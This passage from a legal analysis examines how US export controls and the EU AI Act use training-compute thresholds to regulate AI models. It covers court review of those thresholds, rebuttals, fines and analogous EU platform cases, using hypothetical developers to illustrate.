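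Most companies on the Entity List have a weaker constitutional claim than Ralls did because they are foreign. The Supreme Court stated in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. In earlier cases about terrorist designations, the D.C. Circuit asked whether the organisation had property or a presence in the United States. A Chinese developer with no American office would probably fail that test. One with a subsidiary and bank accounts in California would have a better argument, but it would still have to show that the listing took away something that due process protects. Losing the chance to buy American chips may not count. An American exporter that loses a customer has constitutional rights, but probably not a right to sell to that particular customer.

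### How a court would review the number without the exclusion

Congress could let an agency set a compute threshold without exempting the threshold from the APA. A judge would then ask whether the statute allows the threshold, whether the figure is reasonable, and, if the agency may change the figure, whether Congress had the authority to delegate that power.

Agencies usually win challenges to the figure itself. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to relax limits on media ownership, although data on the likely effects were limited. The Court held that judges only check whether the agency has acted within a "zone of reasonableness" and reasonably explained its decision. As with a threshold in a statute, Tarn would not win by pointing to an equally dangerous model just below the line. It would have to show that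 no sensible reading of the evidence supports a figure anywhere near 10^26, or that the agency ignored something important.

The second approach has worked before against a limit on company size. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to set a reasonable limit on how many subscribers one cable company could serve, and the FCC chose 30% of the national total. The D.C. Circuit rejected the limit in 2001 for lack of evidence. The FCC adopted 30% again, and in *Comcast Corp. v. FCC* (2009) the court struck it down because the agency had not properly accounted for competition from satellite and telephone companies. A compute threshold could fail for a similar reason. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, an agency that kept its old figure without addressing the change would be vulnerable to a challenge. Reviewing the figure every year and publishing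 the reasons for it would make the agency fairly safe.

Whether the statute permits a threshold at all is a harder question for the government, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute after *Loper Bright*. If the best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion, judges identify the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. An agency would have plenty of room if the statute told it to set a compute figure, but a threshold that rests on a general word such as "security" would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

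*Loper Bright* does less for companies on the Entity List. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) observes that BIS relies heavily on the term "national security" to justify its listings and keeps expanding the term's scope without clear justification. But the Court based its ruling on section 706 of the APA, and ECRA exempts BIS from that section. A listed company would have to argue that judges' independence in reading statutes has a basis beyond the APA, and then show that BIS had violated a clear prohibition. Changji would probably lose again today, even though a court applying *Loper Bright* might well prefer its reading of the Act.

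The last issue is delegation. Under the Constitution, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, at a rate the FCC recalculates every quarter. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers argued that Congress had to fix the rate or at least a numerical ceiling. The Court disagreed, six to three, because Congress had described the services the fund should support and required the money to be "sufficient" for them, which ruled out collecting too little or too much.

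By that reasoning, Congress could tell Commerce to set a compute threshold that captures models capable of serious harm to national security, and to revise it as algorithms improve, without specifying a number. A statute that named the relevant harms and the evidence Commerce should consider would be safer, because the three dissenting justices would have demanded tighter limits. A delegation challenge to ECRA would be even weaker. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy.

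### The controls in late 2026

No federal rule now imposes duties based on a model's training compute. BIS has instead set a threshold for data centres. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre abroad that the exporter knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The purpose is to stop those companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

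The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance", which measures the speed of a group of chips, not training compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below what frontier training requires. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice the threshold amount without a licence as a low-volume order.

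If Tarn rents 500 H100s in Norway and 300 in Japan to a company based in Beijing, neither group exceeds the threshold alone. But if the two sites share work over a network as a unified whole, BIS counts them together and Tarn needs a licence. There is no exception for data centres run by American companies. BIS can also write to a company to tell it that it needs a licence for particular items, customers or destinations, which amounts to a designation by letter.

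The rule may go further than ECRA allows. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power to regulate such services, but Congress has not passed it. These facts would help a challenger a great deal under ordinary review, since judges give less weight to an agency's reading when the agency has changed its position, but they count for little under the *ultra vires* standard. Changji also pointed to a pending bill, which would have added human rights abuses to the relevant subsection, and Judge Katsas replied that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command.

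Commerce issued the rule, but its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). In an APA case, a challenger could ask whether Commerce had exercised its own judgment, but section 4821 probably prevents a court from reaching that question here.

Diplomacy has limited the growth of the list more than the courts have. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). BIS has also suspended a 2025 rule that would extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies based on ownership, without naming them. It extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 without taking comments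 first, citing section 4821 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the date matches the end of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports.

In late November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, and six other companies in Southeast Asia. It will presume against granting licences to supply them. The reach of these listings is disputed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that BIS had left out the footnote it normally uses to cover chips made abroad with American technology. BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the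 chip was made.

One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but gave no specific violation by Apex, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue "all legal avenues". In October it had won an initial ruling over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but Congress did not exempt that list from the APA, as it did the Entity List. Alibaba argues that BIS has no facts to justify listing Apex, the argument that the D.C. Circuit refused to examine for Changji.

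## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold that can be contested model by model

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes a compute threshold can argue that the model is not the kind the law targets. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to give reasons for its answer, and the developer can challenge that answer in court. Companies on the US Entity List have no comparable recourse. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble.

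### From 10^25 FLOP to a classification

The Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning developers who offer a model with a wide range of uses on the EU market. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

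The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as of July 2026, gives two tests for systemic risk. A model meets the first if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so compute serves only as evidence for this test. A model meets the second if the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the first test.

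Tarn would cross the European threshold on the third day of training. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model crosses the threshold or Tarn learns that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total compute before the main training run, because they allocate their chips in advance. Tarn would therefore have to notify the Commission based on its plans, reporting the compute to two significant figures and explaining its method.

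Tarn may use the notification to argue that, "exceptionally", its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. As evidence, the Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Since the Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, a model just over the threshold should become easier to defend as the most advanced models improve. Safeguards do not help, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they reduce.

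The provider carries the burden of proof. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission sends it a draft decision, lets it see the file and gives it a chance to respond. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal test. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. A provider that wins must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

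### What counts towards the total

The Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly available, even samples the developer discards. By the same reasoning, it probably includes compute used to generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning, a question that the three American state laws leave open. Providers need not count safety evaluations, failed experiments or the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts. When a larger model's outputs are used to train a smaller one, a method called distillation, providers may also leave the larger model's training out of the smaller model's total. This exclusion gives a developer with a very large model an easy way to produce capable smaller ones below the threshold.

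The discarded samples can decide a case. Suppose Lisle, an imaginary developer in Ghent, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments into which models divide text. For some dense transformers, a type of language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission suggests a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If Lisle's model is one of these, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But one trillion of the training tokens were the best tenth of ten trillion generated by another of Lisle's models. Generating a token takes roughly a third of the operations needed to train on it, so if the two models are the same size, the ten trillion tokens add 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Lisle has to notify. If only the tokens it kept counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24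 FLOP, below the threshold.

The guidelines also allow an error margin of 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10^25. The Act's threshold has no such margin. A developer that took care and made an honest mistake should still avoid a fine, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches.

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission, which presumes that the new version has it too. The finished Tarn model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company adapting it could use up to 4 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. But if Tarn keeps its figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes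 a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cut the limit for Tarn's customers to one-twelfth. The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large at present.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do constrain the Commission to some extent. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines on a cartel of heating-pipe manufacturers, the Court held that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice without reasons compatible with equal treatment.

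### Designation, the list and the power to change the number

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act tells it to consider seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
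- benchmark results and other evidence of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel is now in place. The Commission can also designate a model if the provider should have notified it about the model but did not.

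A provider may ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that arose since the designation. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose rebuttal the Commission has rejected, even if the most advanced models have since become far more capable than its own.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Unlike the Entity List, this list names models, and the duties come from a model's classification, not from its appearance on the list.

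The threshold is easier to change than its American counterparts. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it, or to add benchmarks, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule that can alter non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July but left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

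### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 it also gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Its AI Office enforces these rules and prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues".

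The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks, according to Mondaq. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had not named the companies or found any breach (Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)).

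Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The AI Office evidently has its own view of which models those are, but the public cannot check it. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced any designation or decision on a rebuttal. No developer appears to have challenged a classification in court, so how the EU courts would treat one has to be worked out from the treaties and from cases about other laws.

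### A provider whose rebuttal fails

Suppose Lisle notifies the Commission of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and argues that the model is far behind the best models of 2026. If the Commission rejects the argument, Lisle can bring an action for annulment in the General Court under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

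Under Article 263, anyone may challenge an act addressed to them, so Lisle, which received the decision, has standing without further proof. A developer in California or Beijing would have standing on the same basis, but a Chinese company on the Entity List may have no constitutional rights in an American court. Lisle has two months from the day the Commission notifies it to sue, plus a standard ten days for distance, whereas plaintiffs have six years to bring most claims under the American APA. If the Commission notifies Lisle on 1 March, it must sue by 11 May.

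If Lisle misses the deadline, the decision becomes final, and Lisle cannot contest it later to fight a fine. If a provider notifies the Commission without making any arguments, its model has systemic risk by operation of law, and there is no Commission decision to challenge. A company that may want to go to court should therefore submit a rebuttal first, even a weak one.

Lisle's best argument may be that the Commission set too high a standard of proof. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but under its guidelines the Commission also considers whether they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word isn't in Article 52 but comes from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms. The EU courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so if they found that the Commission had demanded too much, they could annul the rejection without assessing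 Lisle's model.

On technical questions, such as whether the benchmarks put the model near the frontier, the courts defer more to the Commission and look for a manifest error, but they still examine the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a carton manufacturer's merger with a maker of plastic-bottling equipment because of what the merged company might do in future. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Lisle could also complain that the Commission failed to hear it or give adequate reasons. ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon have brought similar cases about size thresholds in other EU laws.

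If Lisle won, the General Court would annul the rejection, but it cannot declare that the model has no systemic risk, so the Commission would have to decide again. In the meantime, Lisle would probably still have the duties, because the presumption comes from the Act and a pending rebuttal does not suspend it.

Interim relief has the same weakness. Suing does not automatically suspend a decision, but under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU the court can suspend it or order other temporary measures. The claimant must show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the court weighs the interests on both sides. Suspending a rejection would still leave Lisle with a model that the Act presumes to be risky, and EU judges normally refuse to suspend decisions of this kind. Lisle would have to ask the court to relieve it of the duties themselves, which is a much bolder request. A provider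 designated under Annex XIII is better placed, because the designation itself creates the duties. But either company would struggle to show irreparable harm, because the courts usually regard compliance costs as reparable unless they threaten the company's survival. Forced disclosure of trade secrets would be a stronger ground.

### A provider that dislikes the number

Tarn, by contrast, wants a court to strike down the threshold itself. Its model used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the threshold, and Tarn thinks 10^25 FLOP was a sensible figure in 2023 but no longer is.

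Tarn cannot sue over Article 51 directly, because the two-month period for challenging the Act ran out in October 2024. A suit within the deadline would also have failed, because the Act is not addressed to Tarn. A company may challenge such an act only if the act is of direct and individual concern to it, or if the company qualifies for a narrower exception for regulatory acts.

The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, wanted to challenge the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its customs duty on them. The Court held that the refusal had to affect Plaumann because of attributes peculiar to it, or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else, as if the decision had been addressed to it. Plaumann lost because anyone could start importing clementines. Likewise, anyone with enough money and chips can train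 a model above 10^25 FLOP, so Tarn does not meet the test just because only a few companies do so or because an official could name them all.

The exception covers a "regulatory act" that directly concerns the claimant and needs no implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), seal hunters and traders challenged an EU ban on selling seal products. The Court of Justice held that the exception does not cover legislative acts, meaning laws passed under the EU's legislative procedures. The AI Act is a legislative act, so the exception does not cover it.

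A delegated act is not legislative, so the exception could help Tarn if the Commission changed the rules. Suppose the Commission added a benchmark that covered a smaller Tarn model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The new duties would apply automatically, so Tarn could argue that the rule needed no implementing measure. The Commission might reply that its decisions on notifications are such measures, and the courts have read the term broadly. Tarn would still be safer suing within the deadline, because a company that clearly could have challenged a rule directly, and did not, may lose the right to challenge it later by another route.

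Tarn cannot force the Commission to update the threshold either. Article 265 TFEU allows suits over a failure to act, but a company can complain only about an act that would be addressed to it or would concern it directly and individually. The EU governments that want a new one could sue after calling on the Commission to act. They would have to show that an update had become "necessary", and the courts would probably leave most of that judgment to the Commission.

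That leaves an indirect route, the plea of illegality. Under Article 277 TFEU, a party contesting a decision can argue that the general rule behind it is unlawful, even after the deadline for challenging the rule has passed. In *Simmenthal v Commission* (1979), a meat company used this plea against general rules on the sale of frozen beef, and the court annulled a decision based on them. Tarn would notify its model, argue that it does not present systemic risks, wait for the rejection and sue over it within the deadline. In that lawsuit, it could argue that the presumption in Article 51 is unlawful. If it won, the court would set aside the presumption only in Tarn's case, and the article would remain in force.

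Tarn would probably lose a challenge to the threshold, because EU judges overturn the legislature's complex policy choices only if they are manifestly inappropriate. In *Vodafone* (2010), mobile operators challenged the EU's price caps on roaming calls in an English court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Court upheld the caps. In theory, Tarn could also raise the issue in a national court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so Tarn would need some other dispute, perhaps with a customer, in which the threshold mattered.

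Tarn's strongest argument is that the threshold contradicts the Act's own definition. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, but as algorithms improve, the presumption covers models that are far less capable. The Commission can answer that providers of those models may rebut the presumption, and that it can amend the threshold when necessary. These safeguards make the threshold look proportionate. Tarn's argument would be stronger if the Commission kept rejecting well-founded rebuttals, though those rejections would then be easier to challenge than the threshold. Winning would also not help Tarn much if its model is among the best in the world, because the Commission could find that it has high-impact capabilities without relying on compute.

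### Fines

If Tarn ignored its duties, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for a provider with a turnover of €400 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. Under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine.

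A fine is a decision addressed to the provider, so Tarn could challenge it within the same deadline. In that challenge, it could also argue that the threshold is unlawful, unless it had let an earlier rejection become final. The court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so it can set its own figure instead of sending the matter back to the Commission. It can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. In a 2007 cartel case, the EU courts raised the chemical company BASF's fine by a small amount.

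## ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon: how EU judges have reviewed size thresholds

EU judges do not appear to have ruled on a compute threshold yet, but since 2024 they have ruled on several thresholds for online platforms based on users, turnover or market value. The platforms mostly lost. They could not persuade the General Court that a threshold was set at the wrong level, and they rarely persuaded it that the Commission had wrongly applied one to them. They won when the Commission overlooked recent facts or adopted a counting method in the wrong legal form.

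The cases arise under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes competition rules on "gatekeepers", and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives "very large online platforms" extra duties to deal with illegal content and other risks.

### Rebutting a presumption

Like the AI Act, the DMA uses numerical thresholds as evidence that qualitative criteria are met. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and hold an entrenched position. The Act presumes a significant impact if the company offers the same service in at least three member states and has either EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of €75 billion in the last year. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the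 EU. If the service has met both user thresholds in each of the last three years, the Act also presumes an entrenched position.

The Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper in September 2023 because of TikTok, which had 125 million monthly users in the EU. According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper that qualified on market value without meeting the turnover test. In court, it accepted that it had passed the thresholds but argued that the presumptions were wrong in its case because most of its value came from its business in China, its users also used other networks, and it was a challenger to Meta and Google.

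ByteDance also argued that a company need only raise doubts about a presumption. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission*, decided on 17 July 2024. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, though it does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively. Its evidence need not be numerical, but it must bear directly on one of the presumptions, which arguments about the general aims of the DMA do not.

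The court found ByteDance's evidence insufficient. It held that the company could use money earned in China to strengthen its position in Europe, and noted that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. The court also found that the Commission had made a legal error by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, but it let the decision stand because the Commission's other reasons were sound and the error could not have changed the result.

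Rebuttals sometimes succeed. When the Commission designated ByteDance, it also accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. But the court rejected ByteDance's complaint of unequal treatment, saying that the Commission must assess each company individually and is not bound by its decisions about others.

ByteDance appealed, and at a hearing in May 2026 it told the Court of Justice that it had only to "call into question" its gatekeeper status (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would keep the General Court's standard but require the Commission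 to open a full investigation whenever a company meets that standard. He would also limit a company to the rebuttal evidence submitted with its notification. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and should rule in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

The ruling will matter to Lisle, the imaginary developer in Ghent that wants to show that its model, trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is far behind the frontier. Lisle bears the burden of proof under the AI Act too, but it is not yet clear how heavy that burden is. The General Court derived its standard from two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and only "exceptionally" appears in the AI Act's rebuttal clause. Biondi thought the General Court's use of "exceptionally" was "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees, the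 standard will depend more on "manifestly", which the AI Act's clause lacks, and that would help Lisle.

It might not help much. The AI Act lets the Commission reject a rebuttal when the provider has failed to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risk, and a court could read that as requiring more than plausibility. The DMA also has a second stage, the market investigation, in which a company with a plausible case can develop it. The AI Act has no such stage, so Lisle's first set of arguments must be sufficient on its own.

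Biondi's view on late evidence could hurt developers more than it hurt ByteDance. The DMA gives a company up to two months to notify the Commission, but the AI Act gives a developer two weeks and also refers to arguments presented with the notification. If the same rule applied, Lisle would need its benchmark results, or its forecasts, almost as soon as it knew the model would cross the threshold. Its right to answer the Commission's draft decision might reduce this problem, but a careful developer would prepare the rebuttal before training starts.

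### Who counts as a user

The DSA threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Unlike the DMA, the DSA gives a platform above the threshold no chance to show that it is harmless, so these disputes are about how users are counted.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside products from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part makes it an "online platform" in the legal sense. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million users, while Zalando argued for about 30 million, based on the value of the outside sellers' sales. The General Court ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025.

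The judges agreed with Zalando that its own retail business is not a platform. But the DSA counts people who see information from outside sellers, even if they buy nothing. According to the press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), some products had a single page regardless of who was selling them, and shoppers learned the seller's identity only after choosing a size. Zalando could not distinguish users who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and complained that the EU has no common method of counting users.

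A developer with poor records could face the same problem. Suppose Lisle's cluster logs showed 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and Lisle said that 4 × 10^24 of this went on safety evaluations and failed experiments, which the Commission's guidelines exclude. That would put its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. If Lisle could not separate the excluded work from the rest, a court might well let the Commission count the full 1.3 × 10^25. Still, Lisle is in a better position than Zalando because it only has to keep track of its own machines, whereas Zalando had to find out what millions of visitors had looked at.

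The adult site Stripchat lost a similar case on 14 October 2026. Its operator, Technius, had reported 31.8 million users after excluding 49% of its visitors, whom it said had left after viewing one page. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission thought its data already excluded such visits, and counted about 62 million. Similarweb, the analytics firm that had supplied the data, later revised its method and estimated 37.3 million, below the threshold. But the court upheld the designation, assessing it on the information available when the Commission made it, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026).

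By that reasoning, a developer that discovers an arithmetical mistake after the Commission's decision could not use it to have the decision annulled. FLOP estimates can easily vary by a few tens of per cent, and the guidelines allow an error of 30%. Developers near the threshold would therefore benefit from checking their calculations before notifying.

The same focus on the date of the decision helped Meta. On 5 September 2023, the Commission designated Facebook's Marketplace as a gateway under the DMA, relying on information from the previous three years. But Marketplace had changed at the end of July 2023 in ways that affected whether businesses could still sell to consumers there. The General Court of the European Union annulled the designation in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) because the Commission had not properly considered those changes or explained what difference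 they made. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls this the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation.

This gives Lisle a good argument. The Commission's guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If a rival released a much stronger model before the Commission decided, Lisle could say that the Commission had to take it into account. The Commission could answer that Marketplace itself had changed, while Lisle's model had not. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a change in those models is directly relevant to the legal test.

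The court rejected Meta's argument that the Commission had to count only the Messenger users who did not also use Facebook. By analogy, a developer that trains two models on one batch of synthetic data should not expect to split the compute used to generate that data between them.

### Attacking the threshold itself

Amazon based its case on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights rather than on its user count. It argued that the DSA's rule for designating very large platforms violated Charter rights including the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property, equality before the law and freedom of expression. If that failed, it wanted the court to annul particular duties, as Global Freedom of Expression (2026) reports. One requires a platform to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and another requires a public archive of its advertisements. Amazon raised all this in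 a challenge to its own designation, the indirect route that a developer would have to use against the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The General Court dismissed Amazon's case on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they cost money and require complex technical work, but found the interference justified. It held that the legislature has broad discretion and had made no manifest error in thinking that shops with more than 45 million users could pose systemic risks. It also rejected the equality argument, finding the distinction based on user numbers "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", according to *DSA* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling. Zalando had also lost its case, in which it argued that the DSA's rules were uncertain, unequal and disproportionate. Amazon said in a statement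 carried by SpaceDaily that it intended to appeal. Neither company appears to have obtained a ruling on appeal by early December 2026.

Tarn, whose model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, would face the same lenient test if it challenged the compute threshold. But the court's reason for upholding the threshold of 45 million users applies less well to compute. A platform with more users can expose more people to an illegal product, so the number of users measures part of the harm, while training compute is only a proxy for capabilities that might cause harm. The user threshold also stays relevant for longer, because it represents a tenth of the EU's population and the DSA requires the Commission to adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. A fixed compute threshold falls further below the compute used to train frontier models every year.

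The AI Act is more forgiving than the DSA because a developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. The court upheld the DSA's threshold even though it has no exemption for harmless platforms, so it is unlikely to strike down the AI Act's.

On the Commission's figures, TikTok had 2.8 times the required number of users, Zalando 1.8 times and Stripchat 1.4 times. Lisle is closer to its threshold, with 1.1 times the required compute, and might complain that a rival with an equally capable model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is not covered. As an attack on the threshold, this would almost certainly fail, since every numerical line separates similar cases. Lisle's small margin would be more useful in a rebuttal. The DMA's preamble treats the margin above a threshold as relevant evidence, and the court relied heavily on TikTok's wide margin when it rejected ByteDance's arguments. The AI Act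 guidelines also consider the margin.

### Duties while a case is pending

ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its DMA duties until judgment. It argued that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm, partly by exposing confidential information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown a real risk that the information would be disclosed. But the court agreed to expedite the case, and gave judgment eight months after ByteDance sued.

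In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish the advertising archive. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm without the suspension, but gave more weight to the public interest in avoiding a delay, perhaps of years, in achieving the DSA's aims. A developer that proved its trade secrets were at risk could therefore still have to comply while its case was pending. The Commission would presumably argue that delay is even more harmful when the danger is a catastrophic accident.

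### Winning on the legal form

Very large platforms also pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee, based partly on their number of users. In November 2023 the Commission set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It calculated their user numbers by a common method set out in implementing decisions, which it uses to apply a law. Meta and TikTok sued separately, in cases T-55/24 and T-58/24.

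On 10 September 2025, the General Court of the European Union annulled the Commission's DSA fee decisions for TikTok, in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), and for Meta, in a parallel judgment. The judges called the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, as Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* reports. They held that the Commission should therefore have put it in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block.

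Neither company got its money back at once. Article 264 of the TFEU allows the court to keep an annulled act in force for a time, and here it did so for up to twelve months. This gave the Commission time to adopt the method properly and set the fees again. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission did not need a new delegated act because it could add the method to its existing regulation on fees.

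The Commission has put its rules for counting compute in guidelines, which have even less legal force than the implementing decisions. Lisle's case depends on one of those rules, because its model is above the threshold only if the compute used for the synthetic data it discarded is counted. Lisle could argue that the Commission needs a delegated act to make a rule that determines who has duties.

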